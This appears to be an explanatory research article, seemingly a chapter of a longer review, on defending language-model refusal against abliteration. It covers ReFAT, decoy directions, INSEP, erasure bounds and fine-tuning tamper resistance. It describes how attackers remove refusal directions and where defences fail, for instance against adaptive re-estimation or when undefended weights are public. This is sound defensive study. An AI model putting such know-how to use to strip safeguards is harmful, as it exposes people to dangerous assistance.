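Linear erasure can leave behind information that only a nonlinear classifier can recover. This is a failure in fairness work, but a developer might be able to use it to protect refusal. If attackers look for refusal with linear methods, the developer could train the model to base refusal on information that those methods miss. The model's later layers could still use this information because they are nonlinear.

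### A refusal signal that the averages miss

In the earlier four-point example, the attacker set the first number to zero. Suppose instead that the developer sets it to zero before releasing the model, and trains the later layers to refuse whenever the second number is above 2 or below −2.

| Request | Representation in the released model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, −1) | Answers |
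| Harmless | (0, 1) | Answers |
| Harmful | (0, −3) | Refuses |
| Harmful | (0, 3) | Refuses |

Both groups now have the mean (0, 0), but refusal still works perfectly. An attacker who subtracts one mean from the other gets (0, 0), which gives no direction to remove.

The groups still differ in the second number, which has a variance of 1 among the harmless requests and 9 among the harmful ones. Anyone who compared the groups' spread instead of their averages would notice. The developer has hidden refusal only from someone who compares averages, which is much less than making the numbers fully independent of whether a request is harmful.

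Nobody can pick out by hand the numbers that carry refusal in a real model. Researchers have instead tried to make refusal survive when its direction is removed, to mislead attackers about where that direction lies, and to shrink the difference that reveals it.

### Training refusal to survive the loss of its direction

The most straightforward defence leaves the refusal direction easy to find but trains the model not to depend on it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had noticed that disguises that get harmful requests past a model's refusal tend to shift the model's representation away from the refusal direction. Restoring the usual value along that direction made most of the disguises fail. Removing the direction during training therefore seemed to be a way to imitate many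 attacks at once with little computation.

ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes the direction from the representations of some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It also trains the model on harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers after the refusal direction was removed. The middle column is for models trained on the same examples with the direction left in place.

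| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma (7B) | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

More refusal training helped only somewhat, so most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral came from training with the direction removed. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one point.

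*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) supports the idea behind ReFAT with a controlled experiment in which a Qwen3 model was trained to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the training simulated removing the refusal direction, the model wrote the marker in 99.98% of its responses after the direction was actually removed and in 0.55% before. When the model learned the marker in its normal state, it wrote the marker in 0.14% of responses after removal and 78.31% before. Training can thus tie a behaviour to the state that an attack produces, and behaviour learned only in the normal state may not carry over to that state.

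Later tests of ReFAT gave conflicting results. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested it on six models. After the refusal direction was removed, four answered at most 8.4% of harmful requests, but a Mistral model answered 57.6% and a GLM model 52.9%. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight models and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. After removal, the average score was 0.64 with ReFAT and 0.46 with no defence. *INSEP* used the published default settings for every model, while *Decoy Direction Optimization* tried several settings for most of its models, which may explain part of the difference in results. A developer can't assume that ReFAT will protect a model it hasn't been tested on.

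In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed what models say when they refuse. They suspected that the refusal signal is concentrated in one direction because most refusals are short and formulaic. They trained models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The table gives refusal rates before and after removing one direction.

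| Model | Ordinary refusals | Extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Removing refusal also did more damage to the models with extended refusals, which further helps the defender. In the extended-refusal version of Llama 2, the share of coherent responses fell from 100% to 89.1%, while the ordinary version stayed fully coherent.

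Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result using the distance between the mean representations of harmful and harmless requests. In the smallest model, removing one direction reduced this distance from 76 to 47 with ordinary refusals, but only from 75 to 65 with extended ones. They conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over more directions. The distances fit that account but don't prove it, since in other models the representations of harmful and harmless requests stayed well apart after the models stopped refusing.

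The refusal rates may also be somewhat too high. A language model judged whether each response was safe, so a response that gave only the neutral overview could have counted as a refusal. The study tested only one attack and did not compare the defence with others.

### Planting a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues leave the model's refusal mechanism in place and add a stronger signal to mislead attackers who look for it. They repurpose a few units that contribute little to the network's output. Each unit measures how far a request lies along the true refusal direction and, if the result is positive, writes a large update in a decoy direction at right angles to it. Harmful requests then differ from harmless ones mainly along the decoy direction, so an attacker who subtracts one group's average from the other's finds mostly the decoy.

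They proved a limit on how much of the true refusal signal the attacker's direction can contain. Let *D* be the size of the decoy's contribution to the difference between the averages, *s* the size of everything else in that difference, and *r* the part of *s* that lies in directions that control refusal. If *D* is larger than *s*, then

overlap ≤ *r* / (*D* − *s*).

An overlap of 0 means the attacker's direction is at right angles to every direction that controls refusal, and 1 means it lies in the space those directions span. With *D* = 10, *s* = 2 and *r* = 1, the overlap is at most 0.125.

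But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Removing the difference between two averages makes them equal, whatever the difference consists of, so it can cancel the refusal signal along with the decoy. Suppose harmless requests lie at (0, 0), where the first number is the true refusal signal and the second is the decoy. Two harmful requests have refusal signals of 1 and 3.

| Size of the decoy | Harmful requests | After removing the difference in means |
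|---|---|---|
| 5 × the refusal signal | (1, 5) and (3, 15) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |
| 2 × the square of the refusal signal | (1, 2) and (3, 18) | (0.58, −0.12) and (−0.58, 0.12) |

The decoy in the first row is linear, so both harmful requests lie on one line through (0, 0), and removing that line makes them identical to harmless requests. In the second row the averages also become equal, but each harmful request still differs from the harmless ones, and a nonlinear layer could use that difference to refuse. The units added by Muhamed and colleagues behave roughly like the second row, because the units' output grows with the square of the refusal signal. Real models compute refusal over many layers, so the example captures only part of what happens. But the linear alternatives that Muhamed and colleagues tried did fail. Once the attacker recomputed the direction on the defended model, it answered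 between 68% and 92% of harmful requests.

With the nonlinear decoy, Llama 3 answered 1.8% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was removed, compared with 85.1% without a defence. With decoys in random directions it still answered 72.3%, so the method has to optimise the decoys. The model's general-knowledge score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and it answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 94.8%. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on a single GPU.

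The protection weakened when the attacker repeatedly re-estimated the direction. Even a version with several groups of decoys eventually let through 65% of harmful requests. The best of the defences that retrain the whole model let through 58%, so the problem isn't specific to decoys. Muhamed and colleagues describe their method as a way to make attacks take more effort rather than a complete safeguard.

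In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the refusal signal with small random vectors instead of adding a second signal. The method also adjusts the later layers so that they respond to these vectors as they did to the original signal. The protection was partial, and the method reduced a Gemma model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

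Brugere and colleagues' method, INSEP, is the closest of these defences to the four-point example. It trains the model to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction while still refusing the harmful ones.

For each request, let *p* be the position of its representation along the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. INSEP measures separability as

separability = (mean *p* of harmful − mean *p* of harmless)² / (variance of *p* among harmful + variance of *p* among harmless).

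If the two means are 8 and 5 and both variances are 1, the separability is 9/2 = 4.5. Moving the means to 7 and 6 and raising both variances to 4 reduces it to 1/8. The model can't lower the ratio by making all its numbers smaller, since halving them would divide both the top and the bottom by four. In a small Llama model, training reduced the gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33.

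INSEP recomputes the refusal direction at every training step. Moving the difference between the means to a new direction therefore has no benefit, because the next step would measure the new direction.

An average over random requests could hide a few that remain easy to tell apart, so Brugere and colleagues train on the hardest cases. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at random.
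2. Whiten their representations, and find the direction along which the harmful requests lie farthest from the harmless average relative to their spread.
3. Choose the 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests that are most separable along that direction.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the separability of those requests along their own refusal direction.

The third step requires the computer to compare only 4,225 pairs of choices, even though there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from 128. Once the requests are in order along the direction, the best choice from each group is always an unbroken run. Each group has 65 such runs, which gives 65 × 65 pairs.

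A model could easily reduce separability by losing the ability to recognise harm. Three further losses discourage this:

- The refusal loss rises if the model stops giving the refusals that the original model gave to harmful requests.
- The compliance loss rises if it stops giving the original model's answers to harmless requests.
- The prefill loss rises if it fails to refuse a harmful request when its reply already begins with words of agreement.

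Training minimises a weighted sum:

*λ*₁ × (separability / initial separability) + *λ*₂ × refusal loss + *λ*₃ × compliance loss + *λ*₄ × prefill loss.

Brugere and colleagues retrained a Qwen 2.5 model without some of these terms to see what each contributes. Without the separability term, harm after removing one direction rose from 0.052 to 0.381. Without the compliance loss, the model still rarely gave harmful answers, but it refused 29% of harmless requests and answered only 58% of questions directly.

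### How INSEP differs from linear erasure

Brugere and colleagues consider linear erasure the method most closely related to theirs, but say that erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests would remove refusal itself. That is a reasonable expectation for an ordinary chat model, but it isn't true of every possible network. In the earlier comparison, network A stopped refusing after erasure, but network B still refused. INSEP's losses in effect train a network like A to become one like B before an attacker receives it.

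INSEP also does not achieve linear guardedness. In the small Llama model, Brugere and colleagues measured how often a harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a harmless one. INSEP lowered this figure from 0.997 to 0.488, no better than guessing. But a linear classifier using a different direction still separated the two groups with a score of 0.999.

This is possible because the group means, unlike those in the four-point example, were not exactly equal. The squared distance between them had fallen from 5.06 to 0.05. A tiny difference can still identify a request's group if the requests within each group vary even less in the same direction.

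The remaining signal was of little use for removing refusal. Removing the direction that still separated the groups gave a harm score of 0.036, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues think this direction reflects the topic of a request rather than the decision to refuse, because it already separates the groups in the first layer of the original model. The gap between what a probe can detect and what the model uses helps the defender here, although it helps an attacker in other cases.

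### How well INSEP protects refusal

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and subjected each to five attacks, four of which edit the model's parameters. They ran most of the tests nine times, with three runs of the attack for each of three training runs.

Because a broken model can score low on harm without refusing anything, they combined several measures:

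composite = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of general knowledge kept).

Directness is the share of responses that answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Defence | Harm after removing one direction | Average harm, five attacks | Over-refusal | Directness | Composite |
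|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.504 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 0.471 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.696 | 3.9% | 98.8% | 0.291 |
| Random aliases | 0.041 | 0.063 | 33.0% | 52.7% | 0.416 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.075 | 6.4% | 99.5% | 0.864 |

Random aliases led to slightly less harm than INSEP, but the model using them answered only about half of its questions directly. The same attack did the most harm to both the undefended model, where it scored 0.847, and the INSEP model, where it scored 0.171.

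INSEP's composite score averaged 0.799 across all eight models, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 for the undefended models. Its lead was larger when Brugere and colleagues counted only the most harmful attack on each model, averaging 0.741 against 0.403 for the runner-up. Its weakest result was on Mistral, where harm was still 0.318 after one direction was removed, compared with 0.720 for the undefended model.

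### Whether the protection carries over

In the fairness experiments, protection against one reader, such as a classifier with a particular kernel, often failed against another. INSEP has the same weakness against reading, because a newly fitted linear reader could still detect nearly every harmful request.

INSEP's protection against attacks carried over much better. Average harm for the five attacks ranged from 0.036 to 0.113 with INSEP, and from 0.339 to 0.820 without a defence. When the attacker estimated the refusal direction from a set of requests not used in INSEP's training, harm in the small Llama model was 0.033, compared with 0.489 without a defence.

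This is probably because an attacker has to detect refusal and also find a change that stops it while leaving the model useful.

The results still show signs of the fairness pattern. On four of the eight models, the most harmful attack on INSEP was one its training objective doesn't target. In another test on the small Llama model, Brugere and colleagues let the attacks search more widely than the training had covered. Worst-case harm averaged 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Widening the training to match reduced it to 0.133. A defender can close such gaps after finding them, but the attacker can choose where to look once the model is public.

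### Limits that the researchers state

Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a refusal direction harder, but doesn't make removal impossible. They treat retraining as a separate threat and left it out of their main comparison. They also did not test attackers who use optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model. This matters because every defence that Muhamed and colleagues tested against a persistently adapting attacker became much weaker.

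The comparison has two other limits. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although the result with unfamiliar requests suggests this made little difference. Also, none of the attacks that edit parameters used a nonlinear method to find refusal. Brugere and colleagues know of no such attack but expect someone to develop one. In the four-point example, it would only need to compare the groups' variances, which are 1 and 9.

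Hiding refusal also requires keeping the original model secret. Truong, like Muhamed and colleagues, assumes that the attacker never obtains the undefended version, since anyone who has it can attack that instead. Their methods therefore can't protect models whose undefended versions are already public.

Russinovich assumes instead that attackers will succeed in removing refusal. His method trains the model so that, once refusal is gone, it answers dangerous requests fluently but gets a crucial element wrong. In seven of the eight models he tested, 51% to 90% of such answers contained a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. The method is meant to make removing refusal less useful, but an attacker who can check the answers against another source could still pick out the correct ones.

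## Whether working refusal can be hidden from every reader

The defences described so far hide refusal from attackers who search for it in particular ways, such as comparing averages. A perfect defence would hide it from every reader, however complicated. Some fairness methods offer this kind of guarantee for attributes such as gender and age, but the theorem behind them rules it out for refusal. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, some reader of its representations can tell the two apart.

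### Guarantees that cover every reader

The guarantees limit what the best possible adversary could achieve. Fairness researchers score an adversary *h* by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups:

balanced accuracy(*h*) = ½ × [ P(*h* = 0 | group 0) + P(*h* = 1 | group 1) ]

Blind guessing scores 50%, even if one group is much larger. Always guessing the larger group also scores 50%, because it is right about everyone in that group and nobody in the other.

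Let *h*\* be the adversary with the highest balanced accuracy. Then every yes-or-no decision *g* based on the representation satisfies

gap(*g*) ≤ 2 × balanced accuracy(*h*\*) − 1,

where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of yes answers. This is the bound that Madras and colleagues proved, since their score for an adversary equals twice its balanced accuracy minus one.

The best adversary guesses, for each representation, the group in which that representation is more likely. With an ordinary neural network, nobody can calculate these likelihoods exactly, because many different inputs can lead to the same representation. Two methods avoid this problem by restricting the encoder.

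*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) uses a separate reversible encoder for each group. Running the encoders backwards from a representation identifies the one person in each group who would have received it. The engineer can then calculate the representation's likelihood in each group from how common that person is there, correcting for how much the encoder stretches the data at that point. Training makes the two likelihoods as similar as possible. If Δ is the largest difference between the groups' rates of "yes" that any yes-or-no reader can produce, no adversary can guess the group with balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2.

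The table compares how accurately an adversary recovered the protected attribute under this method and under three kinds of adversarial training. The task was to predict income from census records.

| Method | Income accuracy | Adversary of the type used in training | Different adversary | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
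| Madras and colleagues' method | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

A different adversary recovered the attribute 85.2% of the time after MaxEnt-ARL had seemed to remove it completely. The limit for fair normalizing flows held against the adversary in this test, but it applies to an estimate of the data distribution, so it could fail if that estimate were poor.

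Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, avoided this problem by using a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so the engineer only has to count how many people from each group it contains. Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | Group 0 |
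| 2 | 30% | 30% | Either |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | Group 1 |

If the adversary guesses group 0 for cell 2, it correctly classifies 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. No decision can then have a gap above 0.30. A lender that approved only the people in cell 3 would reach that limit.

The counts come from a sample, so FARE adds a margin of error and produces a limit that holds with 95% confidence. In one test on health records, with age as the protected attribute, the certified limit was 39.1 percentage points and an ordinary classifier had a gap of 26.2. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. The certified limit can be far above the measured gap. On another prediction task, it was 73 points, while the measured gap was at most 20.

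*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. The method trains an encoder, trains an adversary against it, and tests that adversary on held-out data. If the test can't confirm that the gap is within the chosen limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test a second encoder on the same data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

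On three datasets, the gap stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. But the proof assumes the test uses the best possible adversary, while in practice it uses a trained network. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed how far a trained adversary can fall short of the best one. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by training the adversary after the encoder is fixed, but a better adversary could still exist.

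### Running the bound backwards

The bound also implies that if any decision has a large gap, the best adversary must be strong. None of these papers applies the bound to refusal, so what follows is an inference from their theorem.

Let the two groups be harmful and harmless requests, and let refusing be the decision. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. The gap is 0.89, so

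balanced accuracy(*h*\*) ≥ (1 + 0.89) / 2 = 94.5%.

Such a reader can take the model's full internal state at some layer, run the remaining layers, and label the request "harmful" if the model refuses. This label is correct for 95% of harmful requests and 94% of harmless ones.

A model therefore cannot refuse selectively if its state at any layer is fully independent of harmfulness. Every reader would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model would have to refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. Even if hiding were only partial, so that no reader could exceed 55%, the gap between the two refusal rates could be at most 0.10. A model that refused 6% of harmless requests could then refuse no more than 16% of harmful ones.

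Many language models choose their words partly at random, but the same bound still holds for the average probability of refusing in each group.

The bound gives a minimum for the best reader's balanced accuracy, which may be much higher. Suppose a model refuses only 20% of disguised harmful requests and 6% of harmless requests. The bound then guarantees that some reader has a balanced accuracy of at least 57%. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that models often represent a request as harmful even when they accept it.

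In some cases, harmfulness is also hidden from every reader, but only because the model has no information about it either. For example, a locksmith and a burglar might type the same question about locks. If the model receives only that text, its representations will be the same for both, so it can't refuse one and answer the other.

### One position, one direction and the whole state

The bound applies to the representations at all token positions in a layer, since the later layers receive all of them. If a model begins to answer and then refuses, these include the representations of its own words. The bound doesn't guarantee that a reader can succeed using only one position. Attention can bring in information about harm from earlier tokens, so a model could refuse even if the last position in some layer contained none. INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, reduces separability only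 along one direction at the final position of the prompt, so its success doesn't conflict with the bound.

A separate theorem suggests that, in principle, the representation at even one position is usually enough to distinguish prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different representations at the last token. The parameter settings that would make two prompts coincide take up no volume in the space of possible settings, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Random starting values avoid these settings with probability 1, and ordinary training doesn't move the parameters onto them. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same representation.

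If the text of a request determines whether it is harmful, its last representation therefore does too, even in a model that nobody has trained to refuse. Standard training doesn't make representations fully independent of harmfulness, so a developer would have to impose that independence deliberately. The theorem has exceptions. Someone could set the parameters by hand so that the model treats two tokens as identical, and rounding the model's numbers to save memory can also make representations coincide.

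But two representations can differ by so little that only an impractically precise reader could use the difference. In the worst case, the reader would need a list of every possible prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues could efficiently reconstruct a prompt from its representations at all positions, but they left efficient reconstruction from the last position alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2's hidden states determine the input, but that recovering it efficiently is difficult.

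### A reader that exists may be hard to find

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, considered encoders that give every input its own representation. They showed that for some data distributions, a perfect reader of the protected attribute exists, but an auditor who learns from a limited sample can do no better than chance.

This could happen if, for example, a coin toss had assigned a group to each of an enormous number of possible representations. Someone with the complete list of tosses could read the group perfectly. An auditor with 10,000 examples would know only those 10,000 tosses and would have to guess the group for any new representation.

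Gitiaux and Rangwala's remedy is to add random noise to the representations. The noise blurs neighbouring representations together, so a reader can no longer depend on tiny differences between them. An auditor can then reliably estimate the worst possible gap, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

A good reader is much easier to find for refusal than for the coin tosses, because anyone with a copy of the model already has one in its later layers. But running those layers only reveals whether the model refuses, which the attacker could have seen from its answer. To work out what to change, the attacker needs a simpler description of refusal, such as a direction. The bound doesn't guarantee that one exists, because the only reader it guarantees may be as complicated as all the remaining layers together. A developer can therefore still try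 to hide refusal from simple readers, even though hiding it from every reader is impossible.

An attacker who finds a simple reader may still be unable to remove refusal. In Brugere and colleagues' small Llama model, removing the direction that a successful linear reader used did little to stop refusal. Whether an attacker can remove refusal depends on which changes are possible and how much they damage the model, and the bound doesn't cover either factor.

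### What full independence costs

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information a representation can keep if it is fully independent of an attribute. Let *X* be the original representation, *A* the attribute and *Z* the new representation. Then

information that *Z* keeps about *X* ≤ *H*(*X* | *A*),

where *H*(*X* | *A*) is the average number of bits needed to identify *X* for someone who already knows *A*. The result assumes a finite number of possible representations, each of which occurs in only one group. With two equally common groups, the limit is then just one bit below the total information in *X*.

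One bit sounds like a small price, but the information that remains may be of little use. Consider four equally common requests, which take two bits to tell apart:

| Request | Group | New representation |
|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | Harmless | *z*₁ |
| How to plant a garden | Harmless | *z*₂ |
| How to forge a prescription | Harmful | *z*₁ |
| How to use a stolen bank card | Harmful | *z*₂ |

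Both values are equally common in the two groups, so no reader can recover harmfulness. The new representation keeps one bit, which is the most the theorem allows. But a model that receives *z*₁ gets the same input whether the user asked about bread or a prescription, so it has to treat both requests the same way. The remaining bit would identify the request only if the model also received information about whether the request was harmful.

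In this example, every harmless request has an equally common harmful partner. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* requires this kind of matching between the groups for an erasure method to reach the limit, and considers the limit out of reach without it. That is correct for methods that always give the same output for the same representation. A method that uses randomness can sometimes reach the limit anyway:

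| Original representation | How common it is | New representation |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 50% of group 0 | Always *z*₁ |
| *x*₂ | 50% of group 0 | *z*₂ with probability 80%, *z*₃ with probability 20% |
| *x*₃ | 90% of group 1 | *z*₁ with probability 5/9, *z*₂ with probability 4/9 |
| *x*₄ | 10% of group 1 | Always *z*₃ |

Both groups now produce *z*₁ 50% of the time, *z*₂ 40% and *z*₃ 10%, so nobody can infer the group from the new representation. Someone who knows the group can still recover the original representation exactly, so no other information is lost. A harder problem than unequal groups is that the useful information may be the same information that reveals the attribute.

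### Keeping everything except the attribute

The method of Simai and colleagues, published in October 2026, aims to keep everything that doesn't reveal the attribute. It uses a conditional autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns the original representation *X* into a new one, *Z*. A decoder then tries to reconstruct *X* from *Z* and the attribute *C*. Since the decoder receives *C* separately, *Z* doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

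reconstruction error + *λ* × dependence between *Z* and *C*,

where *λ* sets the balance between the two goals.

Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and *Z* is fully independent of *C*, then *Z* keeps as much information about *X* as any such representation could. The core of the proof is one equation. When *Z* is independent of *C*,

information that *Z* keeps about *X* = *H*(*X* | *C*) − *H*(*X* | *Z*, *C*).

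The last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains given both *Z* and *C*. Perfect reconstruction leaves none, so the method reaches the same limit as before, *H*(*X* | *C*).

The theorem assumes that *X* is built from the attribute *C* and everything else, *U*, and that *C* and *U* are independent. If part of *U* revealed *C*, the method couldn't keep all of *U* and still erase *C*. With a finite number of representations, this assumption again requires the groups to match. Each value of *U* produces one representation in each group, and independence makes the two equally common within their groups.

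The method worked well on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, even though gender isn't independent of everything else in a biography. The table compares it with Obliviator, the earlier method of Akbari and colleagues, at similar levels of leakage. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
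|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Obliviator's higher figures come from a version that had access to the profession labels during erasure. The conditional autoencoder did better without them.

Even so, the new representations still depended weakly on the author's race. Simai and colleagues used a statistical test for any dependence between the two on two sets of tweets. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected none in 20 attempts on either set. With samples of 5,000, it detected some in 13 of 20 attempts on one set and 10 of 20 on the other.

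They also simulated what happens when the independence assumption fails. In the simulation, "everything else" was three numbers, and they made the attribute depend increasingly on one of them. Leakage stayed at chance throughout, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost fully recoverable. The related number became steadily harder to recover, because keeping it would have revealed the attribute.

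### Whether harmfulness can be separated from everything else

Harmfulness seems a poor fit for the independence assumption. A few edits can turn a biography of a female surgeon into one of a male surgeon without changing the career it describes, but turning a harmful request into a harmless one usually means changing what the user wants. A representation that hid whether a user wanted to embezzle an employer's money or manage it honestly would hide what the user was asking for.

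Simai and colleagues also applied their method to toxic language, using representations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic 71.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. Any representation that fully preserves those topics must therefore allow some reader to predict toxicity at least that well. Toxic prompts aren't the same as harmful requests, but topic probably predicts harmful requests at least as well, since many concern a few subjects such as weapons, drugs and fraud.

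A developer could weaken this link by collecting harmful and harmless requests on the same topics and in similar wording, so that harmfulness is more nearly independent of topic and wording in the training data. Harmfulness would still depend on the user's aim, and real users wouldn't send requests in matched pairs. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe also still detected harmful prompts when the wording was matched.

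The toxicity experiment also shows how a reader can recover information that seems to be gone. Simai and colleagues tested an older method that shifts and rescales the representations of toxic prompts so that their averages and spread match those of non-toxic ones. Newly trained probes then recognised toxicity 71.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% in the original representations. After the researchers reversed the method, probes scored 84.9%. A developer who hid harmfulness with a reversible step inside an open-weight model would have the same problem, because readers could use the published parameters to reverse it.

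Fair normalizing flows would face a further difficulty, because their encoder treats the groups differently and so needs a group label for each input. A hiring company can get this label from an application form, but a language model would have to infer whether a request was harmful. The layer where it did so would contain the information that the encoder was supposed to hide.

The bound also applies to the attacker, since it holds for any decision, not only refusal. Suppose that after an attack, 80% of the model's answers to harmful requests contain harmful instructions, compared with 1% of its answers to harmless ones. The gap is 0.79, so some reader of the model's internal state can separate the two kinds of request with a balanced accuracy of at least 89.5%. If an attacker made the state fully independent of harmfulness, the model would give harmful instructions equally often to people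 who asked for them and people who didn't. A model has to represent what a harmful request asks for in order to answer it, which helps explain why Llorente-Saguer could still recognise harmful requests so easily in models without a refusal direction.

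## Whether hiding or removing information makes a model hard to change back

Fairness guarantees cover anything someone later computes from a released representation, but they assume that the representation stays the same. That assumption was reasonable in the arrangement Zemel and colleagues proposed, where the vendor never gets the encoder. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does get the encoder, and can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) until its representations change. The balanced-accuracy bound also describes the model only as released, and Brugere and colleagues left retraining out of their main tests of INSEP.

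Retraining can unintentionally undo fairness work. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) found that changing language models before fine-tuning did very little to reduce bias in the resulting classifiers. The fine-tuning data affected bias much more, and even slight changes in how often words occurred together in that data had a significant effect.

### What a reader finds and what training changes

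A reader works with the numbers that a model computes now, while training depends on how those numbers would change if the parameters changed slightly. The current numbers don't determine how they would change, just as the height of a road at one point doesn't determine its slope there.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show this with a model with one parameter, *a*. The input *X* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attacker wants the model to output *X*. The model's representation is *aX*, and the developer releases the model with *a* = 0. Every input then produces 0, so the representation is independent of the right answer.

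The attacker's training minimises the average of ½(*aX* − *X*)², which equals ½(*a* − 1)². The slope of this error at *a* = 0 is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, after which the model is right every time.

With two parameters, the same lack of information can lead to opposite results. Suppose the representation is *abX* and the attacker trains *a* and *b* with the same step size.

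| Released parameters | What readers can recover | After one update | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | Nothing | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Zero |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | Nothing | *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | Unchanged |

The slope for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so when both are zero, both slopes are zero and this kind of training never changes them. A tiny random change to the parameters would let training start, so the second row isn't a practical defence. No probe could tell the two released models apart, because both output 0 for every input.

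Something similar can happen in a larger network. Suppose the early layers compute useful features and the last layer multiplies them by a matrix, *W*. Setting *W* to zero makes the output constant, which removes all the information from it. But the effect of a small change to *W* depends only on the features, which haven't changed. Rosati and colleagues prove that the output therefore responds to changes in the last layer's parameters exactly as it did before the removal.

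### Why information cannot certify a recovery time

To make "hard to change back" precise, Rosati and colleagues count training updates:

recovery time = the smallest *t* for which the expected error after *t* updates is at most *ε*.

The error is the model's average error on the attacker's examples, and *ε* is the level that counts as success. The answer depends on the attack, including which parameters the attacker trains and with what algorithm. A certificate would be a formula that uses some measurement of the released model to give a lower bound on the number of updates that any attack in a stated family needs.

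The one-parameter model rules out a useful certificate based only on how much information the representation contains. A formula that is valid for every model with zero information must be valid for that one, so it can't guarantee that retraining will take more than one update. The same is true of a certificate based on how much information the parameters contain about a particular set of harmful training data. A developer can reduce that quantity to zero by leaving the data out, but a parameter trained without the data could still be one update away from the right answer.

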